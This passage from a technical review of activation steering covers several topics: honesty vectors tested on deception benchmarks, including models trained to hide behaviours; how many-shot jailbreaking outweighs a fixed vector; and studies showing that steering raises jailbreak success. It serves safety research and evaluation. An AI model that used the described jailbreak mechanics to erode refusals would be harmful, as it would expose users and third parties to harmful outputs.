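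The training data consists of 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answers each scenario under two system prompts that differ only in a closing instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. Herbster and colleagues average the activations over each whole answer, train a linear classifier to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and use the direction it finds as the steering vector. They set the vector's length to the distance between the two groups' average projections onto that direction, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the full gap between dishonest and honest answers.

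They compare three ways of using this direction. The first adds the same multiple of the vector to every token. The other two act only on tokens whose projection is below the classifier's boundary, m. With v again scaled to length one, the target method moves such a token to a fixed projection s:

h ← h + (s − v·h)v

The mirror method pushes it across the boundary by an amount that depends on how far below it started:

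h ← h + 2α(m − v·h)v

For example, with a boundary of 2 and α = 1, a token at 1 moves to 3, its mirror image across the boundary. At α = 4, the strength chosen for honesty on Llama-3.3-70B, the same token moves to 9. A token at 1.9 moves only to 2.7, and one above 2 does not move.

Their results on Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test | No steering | Fixed vector | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
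| New scenarios with a dishonest system prompt, honesty out of 100 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| MASK, honest answers | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us, games won by the crewmates | 49% | – | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench, hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | – | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| MMLU, correct answers | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. Herbster and colleagues tried the fixed vector on only this one of the three outside tests, and it clearly transferred. On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, a vector made the same way raised the score from 63.2% to 78.8%. The gains on Llama were largest for questions about known or provided facts and smaller for questions about statistics.

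In the game Among Us, two impostors have to deceive the other players, the crewmates. Steering only the impostors towards honesty made the crewmates win far more often. Herbster and colleagues left out the fixed vector because it damages the model's general abilities, which would make the impostors lose for reasons other than honesty. The same doubt applies to the target method. It lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 16 percentage points, which is more than the fixed vector did (last row of the table). The mirror method lowered the score by only about 3 points, so the rise in the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 80% with that method is better evidence that honesty made the difference.

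*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, contains models trained to hide a particular behaviour, which an investigating agent has to identify. One of the agent's tools is a fixed honesty vector supplied with the benchmark. The agent found the behaviour in 35% to 39% of cases with this vector, slightly less often than with no steering, and in 83% to 91% with the target or mirror method.

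That difference can't be confidently attributed to the projection-based methods, because the two tools also differ in several other ways. *AuditBench* computes its vector from a single contrasting pair of transcripts, run through each model under investigation, and adds it at layer 40 with a scale of 0.75. Herbster and colleagues made theirs from 50 scenarios on the original model and applied it at layer 26. They credit both the new training data and the new methods. Testing their vector at a fixed strength would have helped to separate the two effects.

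The honesty vector also still worked after further training of the model. Herbster and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated topics and lowered its MASK score to 46.2%. The vector from before this training raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. It only partly corrected the broader misbehaviour, reducing misaligned answers from about 41% to 24% and 21%, respectively.

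### What might explain the difference

Le and Le search for wording that defeats the particular vector in use. The prompts in MASK push the model to lie, but their writers didn't know about the honesty vector, so they didn't tailor the wording to it. A vector could easily withstand prompts like MASK's but fail against wording chosen to defeat it, so the two studies' results don't contradict each other.

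The strength of the steering probably matters as well. On Llama, Herbster and colleagues added four times the gap between dishonest and honest answers, while Le and Le's MD vectors added about one such gap and their PCA vectors possibly much less. When the push is larger, more of it remains after a hostile prompt counteracts part of it. But the larger push also lowered the MMLU score by about 13 percentage points, because a fixed vector pushes just as hard on ordinary questions that need no correction.

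Herbster and colleagues also chose the layer by steering at each one and scoring the answers, whereas Le and Le relied on LayerNavigator. Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including those in the prompt. When they steered only the model's answer, the fixed vector's honesty score on the new scenarios dropped from 75 to 38, not far above the unsteered score of 24. Steering the prompt tokens probably weakens the dishonest instruction as the model reads it.

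The trait and the model could also matter. Honest and dishonest answers formed fairly distinct groups in the 70B model, and Braun and colleagues would expect steering to work when groups are distinct. Many of the vectors in Le and Le's study had little effect even on the original questions. Model size alone is a less convincing explanation, since their 30B model was no easier to steer than their smaller ones.

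Finally, the studies measure success differently. The average MASK score rose from 53.6% to 77.1%, but steering could still have made some answers less honest, a kind of failure that Le and Le's directional rate would detect. The most informative next experiment would be to run Le and Le's search against the honesty vector at full strength and report the gain on every question, along with the unsteered model's answers to the reworded questions.

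## Testing a fixed vector in long contexts and conversations

A long prompt can defeat a fixed vector by adding more and more text that pulls the model towards the unwanted behaviour, while the vector's strength stays the same. In many-shot jailbreaking, for example, attackers fill a prompt with dozens or hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

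Steering can also fail in a long conversation even without an attack, because the edits can accumulate and garble the text. Stronger steering may help when the context has more influence than the vector, but it would probably make garbled text worse, so a test on long inputs needs to distinguish the two failures.

### How examples and steering combine

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation for how many examples it takes to overcome a given vector. It applies when a model has two possible answers to each question, the one a target persona (such as a psychopath) would give and the opposite one. If P is the probability of the persona's answer, its log-odds are log(P/(1 − P)), which equals the logit difference between the two answers.

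Log-odds are convenient because Bayes' rule for updating beliefs adds a term to them for each new piece of evidence. Before any examples, they start at a value b, which is well below zero for a persona that training has suppressed. Each example in which the assistant answers as the persona raises the log-odds.

If every example counted equally, N examples would add N times a fixed amount. But earlier measurements of language models suggest that each further example adds less than the one before, following a power law. If the nth example adds A/n^r, the total is roughly

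A/1^r + A/2^r + … + A/N^r ≈ γN^(1−r), where γ = A/(1 − r)

With r = 0.5, four times as many examples provide twice as much evidence.

For the vector's effect, Bigelow and colleagues rely on the linear representation hypothesis. If the model represents the persona linearly, a linear classifier can read the log-odds from an activation as w·h plus a constant. Adding αv to h changes this reading to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

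The extra term doesn't contain h, so the vector adds the same amount whatever the input. Writing a for w·v gives the full equation:

log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−r)

In Bayesian terms, steering changes the model's prior belief and the examples provide evidence. The persona's answer becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(aα + b)/γ]^(1/(1−r))

For example, suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and r = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model. Without steering, the persona wins after 6² = 36 examples. A vector that subtracts 2 from the log-odds raises this to 8² = 64, and one that subtracts 6 raises it to 12² = 144. The probability of the persona's answer would change like this:

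| Examples in the context | No steering | Steering subtracts 2 | Steering subtracts 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 16 | 12% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 36 | 50% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 88% | 50% | 2% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 98% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

The stronger vector only delays the change. At 36 examples it cuts the persona's answers from 50% to 0.2%, so a test that stopped there would make it look like a near-complete defence. But an attacker could easily fit 144 examples into a current model's context, since a short yes-or-no exchange takes a few dozen tokens.

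In this equation, the steering gain, measured in log-odds, is aα at every context length. The model's answer changes because the examples eventually outweigh this constant push, which is the failure described earlier as a push that is too weak. Measured in probabilities, the vector's effect would seem to shrink to almost nothing by 256 examples.

### How well the equation fits

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five sets of persona questions from the model-written collection used in the previous section's studies. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the persona would answer "Yes" to half of them.

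Bigelow and colleagues made a vector for each persona with Contrastive Activation Addition and applied it at the layer where it worked best. They combined 29 steering strengths, positive and negative, with 25 context lengths from 0 to 128 examples. For each combination, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted the parameters a, b, γ and r separately for each persona.

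To check the predictions, they repeatedly left out about three neighbouring strengths, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, and the predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. The equation also fitted other models and tasks:

| Model or task | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossovers |
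|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| Traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | – |
| Labelling financial news with swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

These are strong results for an equation with four fitted numbers. The crossover correlation is the more demanding test, because many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and easy to predict. However, the held-out results are for strengths close to those used to fit the equation, on the same personas and context lengths. They don't show that anyone could predict the crossover for a new persona without first measuring it.

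The claim that enough examples will outweigh any fixed vector also depends on r being below 1. If r were above 1, the evidence from even an unlimited number of examples would add up to a finite total, and a strong enough vector could outweigh it. The tests stopped at 128 examples, so predictions for thousands are extrapolations.

The equation also describes averages, so individual conversations may change sooner or later than N*. N* marks a 50% failure rate, which would be far too high for most safety uses. In the illustrative example, the stronger vector keeps the probability of the persona's answer below 1% only up to about 55 examples, while the crossover is at 144.

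Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, sooner than the smaller models did. One larger model isn't enough to establish a trend, but if more capable models generally learn faster from their context, a vector would have to counter evidence that builds up more quickly.

Making the vector from longer prompts didn't solve the problem. In an exploratory test on psychopathy, Bigelow and colleagues built vectors from prompts that contained examples. After they scaled all the vectors to the same magnitude, those built from the longer prompts had less effect than the vector made from a single question.

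Research on the attention circuits involved in refusal steering may explain the constant shift. It found that steering acts little through attention scores, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. If the vector hardly changes these scores, the model would keep drawing on the examples as before, and the vector's effect would be added to theirs. This is an inference, since persona steering may work differently from refusal steering.

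### Limits on increasing the strength

In the illustrative example, steering has to get stronger as the context grows. Keeping the persona's probability at 12% (log-odds of −2) requires subtracting 6 from the log-odds after 100 examples, 12 after 256 and 28 after 1,024. A fixed vector strong enough for the longest context would overshoot on short ones, and even a controller that adjusted its strength across turns would eventually saturate.

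Bigelow and colleagues found such a limit on Llama-3.1-8B, where the linear effect held for strengths between about −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two kinds of nihilism. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50% whatever the context length. On questions with two possible answers, this means the model was effectively answering at random. A tester who saw persona answers fall from nearly 100% to 50% could easily mistake this for partial success.

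If the illustrative model broke down when steering subtracted more than 12, no controller using that vector could keep the persona's probability at 12% with more than 256 examples. Beyond that, the developer would need another kind of defence, such as limiting how many example exchanges a user can put in a prompt.

An ordinary conversation is probably less one-sided than these tests, in which every example showed the persona. In the equation's underlying model, examples that contradict the persona count as evidence against it. A steered model's replies also become part of the context. If steering works in the early turns, those replies may make the same behaviour more likely later, while early failures may make further failures more likely. (A model's persona can also drift over a long chat without any planted examples, a problem that activation capping tries to address.)

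### Twenty-turn conversations

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested steering in real multi-turn conversations. The goal was to make Qwen3-8B bring a chosen concept, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, into everything it wrote. The paper's method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), is designed to remove unwanted content from a steering vector, such as the travel-writing style that a vector for "islands" could pick up from travel articles.

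CCS starts with example activations for many concepts. It computes an initial direction by subtracting the average over all the concepts from the average for the target concept. It then finds a small set of directions along which the target's activations vary a lot and the other concepts' activations vary little, and keeps only the part of the initial direction that lies within this set. The result is still one fixed vector, added to every token at one layer and scaled in proportion to the length of that token's activation.

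The test used five concepts and six opening prompts for each, giving 30 conversations per method. After the first reply, the user asked a fixed series of general follow-up questions that depended on the earlier conversation. Each conversation had 20 turns, with up to 300 tokens per reply. A language model judged whether each reply contained the concept and whether it was at least somewhat fluent. This table compares the average for the first three turns with the average for the last three:

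| Method | Contains the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| System prompt, no steering | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Neither | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Linear-AcT rescales and shifts activations at several layers. RepE adds a fixed vector along the main direction in which activations with the concept differ from the average activation without it.

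Contrastive Activation Addition and the system prompt failed in very different ways. With Contrastive Activation Addition, the concept appeared about as often at the end as at the start, so the conversation hadn't outweighed the vector, but the text degenerated, mostly into repetition. With the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but the concept appeared less often. The last column shows both failures as a decline, so it doesn't distinguish them.

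CCS did much better than the older methods, although its fluency also fell, from 98% to 83%. It led the system prompt by 80% to 71% in the final turns, but this comparison used only 30 conversations on five concepts, and the lead could easily change in a larger test.

The older vectors may have done badly partly because they contained more unwanted content. In a separate single-reply test, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of the training examples from one topic. An ordinary mean-based vector then pointed mostly towards that topic (cosine similarity 0.85), and its score fell by 46%. The CCS vector stayed nearly perpendicular to the topic (0.07), and its score fell by only 12%. Unwanted content that does little harm in one reply could do much more when it is added to thousands of tokens, although this experiment didn't test that.

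The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the older methods. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings based on the first reply, not the whole conversation. Contrastive Activation Addition was already producing unfluent text in about a third of its early replies, so weaker steering might have shown the concept less often but kept working for longer. The model also picked the most likely next token every time, which makes repetition more common.

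Sampling settings can greatly affect the results of tests like this. *DIAL* (2026), a study of another steering method described below, reports that in single-turn tests on Llama-3.1-8B, about 42% of steered replies degenerated when the model could sample any token, but none did when it sampled only from the 64 most likely tokens.

The 20-turn test also provides little evidence about whether a conversation can override a vector, because the follow-up questions were neutral and, when CCS was in use, the model's earlier replies usually contained the target concept. Researchers could make the test harder by having the user ask the model to drop the concept, or by including earlier replies that avoid it. They could then count how many turns it takes for the concept to disappear.

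### How edits can build up

Models store the intermediate results that attention needs for each earlier token in the key-value cache, so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. When steering edits a token's activation, the results that later layers store for that token reflect the edit. Each new token's computation then uses those stored results, and steering edits the new token's activation too.

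Steering every token could leave 6,000 edited tokens in the cache after 20 replies of 300 tokens each. A vector with the right strength for one reply could therefore have a larger total effect later in the conversation. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) cites research by Kang and colleagues in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

Editing earlier tokens can help. In the honesty experiments by Herbster and colleagues, steering was much more effective when applied to the prompt tokens as well as the answer. A method that kept edits out of the cache could lose that benefit.

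Vitenko tested a fixed vector that makes fewer edits. It was meant to shorten Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning by reducing how often the model rechecks its work with phrases such as "Wait". To make the vector, Vitenko used one model that describes activations in words and another that turns descriptions back into activations. He rewrote descriptions that predicted doubt so that they predicted the next step of the solution, then averaged the resulting changes in activation.

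The vector is as large as the activation it changes, but VERS adds it only at paragraph breaks, which are about 3% to 5% of tokens. On the full GSM8K test set of school maths problems, this cut generated tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

To see whether the effect faded within a long answer, Vitenko steered the model on 120 maths questions and counted paragraphs that opened with a doubt phrase:

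| Position in the answer | No steering | Steered | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Paragraphs 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Paragraphs 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| Paragraphs 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect hadn't faded by the 50th paragraph. Repetition didn't increase, and paragraphs stayed about the same length. The random vector had little effect, so adding just any large vector at those points doesn't explain the result.

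The test counts only English doubt phrases. On harder competition problems, the steered model switched to Chinese in 37% of its answers, and the test would have missed any doubts written in Chinese. Steering also lowered accuracy on those problems by 7 percentage points, though the text didn't necessarily look garbled. A test of long reasoning should therefore check final answers as well as fluency.

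Vitenko also measured the effect of the cache directly. He took 789 steered answers, containing 1.93 million tokens, and ran the same text through the model again with and without the edits. Immediately after an edit, the probability of the next token differed between the two runs by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of those tokens had probabilities within 20% of their unedited values. The effect of the edits therefore built up very little with this vector and schedule.

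These results don't contradict those of Xenos and colleagues, because VERS makes about 36 edits in a typical answer, while Xenos and colleagues edited every token. Spacing out the edits may have prevented the build-up, but the studies also used different models, vectors and tasks. Testing this would require comparing two versions of the same method, one that applies a vector at every token and one that applies the same vector only at paragraph breaks, with strengths adjusted so that both initially have the same effect.

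VERS's schedule also won't suit every use of steering. An edit at a paragraph break can change how the next paragraph starts, which is what is needed to prevent "Wait". But keeping a model honest or in character may also require steering mid-paragraph.

### Finding out which failure has occurred

Vitenko's method of rerunning the same text can help diagnose other steering systems. Suppose that a steered model has failed by turn 15 of a conversation. The tester can keep the text of the first 14 turns and have the model produce the next reply in four ways:

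| Cache for the first 14 turns | Steering on the new reply | What the run helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| With edits | On | The original failure |
| Without edits | On | Whether the edits in the cache caused it |
| With edits | Off | Whether those edits do damage without a further push |
| Without edits | Off | What the conversation's text does without steering |

If removing the edits from the cache makes the reply fluent, the edits probably caused the disfluency. The developer could then try fewer edits, weaker steering or a cleaner vector. If the reply is fluent in every run but lacks the intended behaviour, and steering still clearly increases the logit difference, the context has probably outweighed the vector. If steering no longer increases the logit difference, or now reduces it, the vector no longer works in that context, and neither the cached edits nor a competing context is enough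 to explain the failure.

If the first 14 turns already contain repetitive text, the model may also continue the repetition without any edits. By the reasoning behind Bigelow and colleagues' equation, the garbled replies would serve as examples for the next one. Early damage could then persist after steering stops, and removing those replies from the conversation might be the only fix. Xenos and colleagues' results can't separate this effect from damage in the cache, since both would make the text steadily worse.

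### Adjusting the edit at each token

*DIAL* replaces the fixed vector with a new direction u and threshold τ for each token, based on a written instruction and the 16 most recent edited activations. Like the target method of Herbster and colleagues, it changes an activation only if its projection is too low. In that case, it raises the projection onto u to τ, then adjusts the length of the result. Depending on the model, one version edited 12% to 67% of tokens at its lowest setting and 77% to 99% at its highest.

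According to the study, this should help in long conversations, because an instruction given once at the start tends to lose its effect, while DIAL acts on every token that needs it. The study reports an advantage for DIAL in multi-turn conversations, even though the training used only single replies. But DIAL's edits depend on the input, so this result isn't evidence that a fixed vector would keep its effect through a long conversation.

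Skipping unnecessary edits might also reduce build-up in the cache, but DIAL's stronger settings still make the text less coherent within a single reply, so a long conversation would start with that damage. On Gemma-2-9B, moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised the average score for expressing a persona from 31 to 91 out of 100 but lowered coherence from 96 to 74.

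## Checking whether steering weakens refusal under jailbreaks

A steering vector can have its intended effect and still make the model easier to jailbreak. A developer might steer a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, or to format its answers neatly, and also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. The usual safety test, which sends the steered model plainly harmful requests, can miss this weakening almost completely.

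### Fewer needless refusals, less resistance to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé, whose definitions of specificity came up earlier, tried to stop four small chat models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play. They compared five kinds of edit:

- adding a difference-in-means vector
- adding the direction that a linear classifier finds
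- adding a supervised vector, trained directly to make the desired answers more likely
- adding a ReFT-r1 vector, which combines a classifier with that kind of training
- partial orthogonalisation, which finds a direction for needless refusals, takes out some of its overlap with justified refusals, and removes what is left from the activations

Each method learned from 256 examples. Where a method had an adjustable strength, Goyal and Daumé chose the value that best separated harmless from harmful requests on a validation set. The steering was therefore already tuned to preserve refusals of harmful requests without a jailbreak. They then made 2,500 prompts by adding each of 25 jailbreak prefixes from a public collection to each of 100 harmful requests. The safety score is one minus the harmfulness that an automatic classifier assigns to the answers.

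This table gives each unsteered score, with the range of changes across the five methods in brackets:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
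| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

On Llama-3.1-8B, four of the five methods changed safety on plain requests by 0.04 or less, and the fifth, the classifier's direction, lowered it by 0.10. Under jailbreaks, all five lowered safety by 35% to 55% in relative terms.

Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score under jailbreaks at least doubled, from 0.08 to between 0.16 and 0.23. By the same relative measure, it still looks the least affected, with a loss of under 17%, but it started with a much lower harmfulness score than the 8B model, whose score rose from 0.45 to between 0.64 and 0.75.

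The training data for these vectors already included harmful requests paired with refusals as a safeguard. (Partial orthogonalisation has its own version of this safeguard.) Goyal and Daumé also made the other four vectors without those examples and found similar losses. For three of the methods, the average loss under jailbreaks across the four models was 0.17 with or without the examples.

The supervised vector was the exception. Adding the refusal examples cut its average loss from 0.23 to 0.12, but also eliminated its benefit, an average increase of 0.30 in compliance on a hard set of harmless requests. The examples seem to have protected the model mainly by leaving the needless refusals in place.

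### Why plain requests hide the damage

Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. They plotted the layer 20 activations along the two directions in which they varied most, and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more compliant in that region will affect both kinds of request.

Suppose the model refuses whenever a harmfulness score, w·h, is above zero. A plain harmful request scores 5. A jailbreak lowers that request's score to 1, so the model still narrowly refuses it. The prop-knife question, which the model needlessly refuses, also scores 1.

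Adding αv changes every score by α(w·v). If this change is −2, the prop-knife question drops from 1 to −1 and the model answers it, as intended. The plain harmful request drops from 5 to 3 and still gets a refusal, so the model passes the usual safety test. But the jailbroken request also drops from 1 to −1, and the model now answers it.

Using this score as feedback wouldn't help, because the controller would get the same score for the prop-knife question and the disguised request. It would need another measurement that differs between them. One may exist, since the plot shows only two of the thousands of directions in the activations.

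Inputs other than jailbreaks also expose this kind of weakness. In a separate experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered the same models to trust a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steering worked, and accuracy without a passage changed by at most 0.07. But when the passage was on topic but didn't answer the question (for example, it named the 1996 champions when the question was about 1994), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25, and Qwen-2.5-7B's fell from 0.25 to at most 0.08. Arguably this is the intended behaviour carried too far, since the steering applies the same push towards trusting the passage whether or not the passage answers the question.

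### Harmless vectors with harmful side effects

As might be expected, a vector against refusal weakens refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) also tested a vector with no obvious connection to refusal. It makes a model answer in JSON, a text format that other software can read. They call safety losses caused by steering for a harmless purpose "steering externalities".

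The JSON vector comes from comparing activations for 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. Steering then sets each activation's projection onto this direction to the average for requests with the instruction. On Llama-2-7B, this raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%. It also raised the attack success rate on 400 plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%, and from 77% to 89% when an automated attacker rewrote the requests in response to the model's replies.

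A second vector, for general compliance, did more damage. It was trained on 100 harmless instructions, each paired with one refusing and one complying reply. On Llama-3-8B it reduced needless refusals from 2 in 100 to none, but the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%. The harm far outweighs the gain, yet a developer who tested only harmless requests would have seen an improvement.

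Two other rewriting attacks also became more successful on Llama-2-7B, but this test used only 50 requests. With JSON steering, the success rate of one attack rose from 10% to 14%, a difference of two requests.

Xiong and colleagues think steering weakens refusal in the first few tokens of the answer, where chat models tend to start either refusing or complying. Steering changed the next-token probabilities most at that point. This would explain the JSON result, because a reply that opens with a bracket is unlikely to become a refusal. They also report that about 60% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side of a two-dimensional plot of activations, but this is much weaker evidence than the token probabilities because that kind of plot distorts distances.

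Using feedback to hold one trait steady does not protect the others. The JSON method measures each activation and corrects it to a setpoint, but it measures only the format.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

A developer would like to know, before running any attacks, which vectors are dangerous. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues partly answer this with a safety audit of Contrastive Activation Addition. They made vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied them to six models at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple template jailbreaks, prefix injection and refusal suppression.

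The table shows how far steering moved the attack success rate on average, in either direction, in percentage points. The last column is the share of the variation between vectors that overlap with the refusal direction explains under prefix injection:

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression | Explained by overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2% |
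| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 | 88% |

Tests with plain requests again revealed little. Under jailbreaks, the change in success rate ranged from a 50-point drop to a 57-point rise, depending on the combination. The rate changed much more for the two largest Qwen models than for the smallest, although the 32B model wasn't consistently worse than the 14B one.

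A trait's name doesn't reliably predict how steering towards it affects safety. Steering towards self-awareness made jailbreaks more successful, while steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them less so. Li and colleagues found that the refusal direction, r, was a better predictor. They computed it from harmful and harmless instructions, as Arditi and colleagues had. Steering tended to weaken safety when the vector pointed against r and to strengthen it when the vector pointed with r. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B under prefix injection, where steering had so little effect that there was little to predict. Under refusal suppression, the vectors' overlap with r explained 88% of the variation on that model too.

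Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap, because the same cosine similarity goes with a bigger change in the success rate. That conclusion is less secure because cosine similarity ignores length, and a longer vector at the same angle pushes further along r. In an August follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) halve their training strength for the 14B model because its activations are larger at the chosen layer. Longer vectors could therefore account for some of the trend.

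If the overlap causes the damage, removing it should undo the damage. Li and colleagues used directional ablation to remove the steering vector's component along r, but did not ablate the model's activations. On average, this undid only 15% to 25% of the change in success rate on the models above 3B, and 11% on the 3B model. For the 14B model under prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

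This repair is surprisingly small, given that overlap with r explained more than 85% of the variation. The overlap probably tracks several changes that occur together, only some of which are caused by the component along r. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may partly rebuild the removed component.

Vectors that appear to improve safety can also make a model refuse harmless requests. On the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points with r, sharply increased these false refusals as its strength rose. The self-awareness vector, which points against r, reduced them. Some of the apparent protection is therefore a general tendency to refuse. Standard knowledge tests would have shown little sign of these changes in refusal, since scores changed by less than 4 points on four of the six models.

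### Tuning on known jailbreaks

An obvious remedy is to include jailbreaks when making the vector or choosing its strength, but Goyal and Daumé object that the result may not carry over to new attacks.

Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler approach without jailbreaks. They rebuilt the compliance vector for Llama-3-8B from 50 harmless requests with helpful replies and 50 plain harmful requests with refusals. With the new vector, the success rate on plain harmful requests dropped from 36% to 5%, close to the unsteered 4%. Under the rewriting attack, it dropped from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% unsteered. This looks better than Goyal and Daumé's result with a similar safeguard. But the new vector removed only one needless refusal per 100 requests, so it may have been safer mainly because it had less effect.

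Li and Kasneci tested the objection directly. Instead of using the known refusal direction, they searched for whichever direction r in the steering vector does the most damage, removed it, and restored the vector's original length. The search minimises

S + λ₁(E − ε) + λ₂F

S measures how much steering lowers the probability of refusal words in the first four tokens of replies to harmful requests. E measures how far the corrected vector's effect departs from the original's intended effect, with a small allowance ε, and F measures any rise in refusals of harmless requests. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ increase while their limits are exceeded, like the integral term in a controller.

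The limit on needless refusals was essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped it for one vector on Llama-3.1-8B, needless refusals rose by 13 points, and dropping both limits raised them by 50 points.

For training, they used harmful requests that were either plain or wrapped in one of three template jailbreaks. They then tested on all of those and on three kinds of automated attack that the training hadn't included. These are the average success rates over three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) at a strength of 1:

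| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The correction also worked on the unseen attacks. Averaged over the three models, the original vectors raised the attacks' success rates by 7 to 22 points compared with no steering, while the corrected vectors changed them by −6 to +2 points. The small remaining increase came from an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. The corrected vectors kept about 88% of their intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and all of it on the other two models.

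Li and Kasneci's claim that the corrected vectors never raised the success rate by more than 5 points holds only for averages over the traits. At a strength of 1.5, the corrected corrigibility vector on Llama-3.1-8B raised the rate by 12.5 points under prefix injection. The training had included prefix injection, but only at strengths of ±0.5, so in this case the correction did not carry over to stronger steering.

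A correction for one vector also doesn't fully work for another. Li and Kasneci averaged the harmful directions from their three traits and removed that average from a sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5-7B. This reduced the increase in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7, whereas a search for that vector specifically brought attack success below the unsteered level. Each search took 90 to 120 minutes on a single data-centre chip, so repeating it is practical.

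This is encouraging evidence against Goyal and Daumé's objection, but the problem was easier because corrigibility and self-awareness have little to do with refusal, so most of the damage can be removed separately from the intended effect. When the goal is fewer needless refusals, the intended effect and the damage may lie along the same direction, as in the prop-knife example, and removing the damage could also remove the intended effect. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with Goyal and Daumé's vectors to test this.

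### Checks before deploying a vector

All the models in these studies are open ones with at most 32 billion parameters, far behind the best current systems, so their numbers can't stand in for a test of the model in question. A practitioner should run the following checks on the steered and unsteered versions side by side:

1. Send plain harmful requests, then the same requests with several categories of jailbreak, including an attack that adapts to the replies. Report each category separately. In Li and Kasneci's tests, a vector that only shortens Qwen2.5-7B's answers made one automated attack 26 points more successful and another 21 points less successful.
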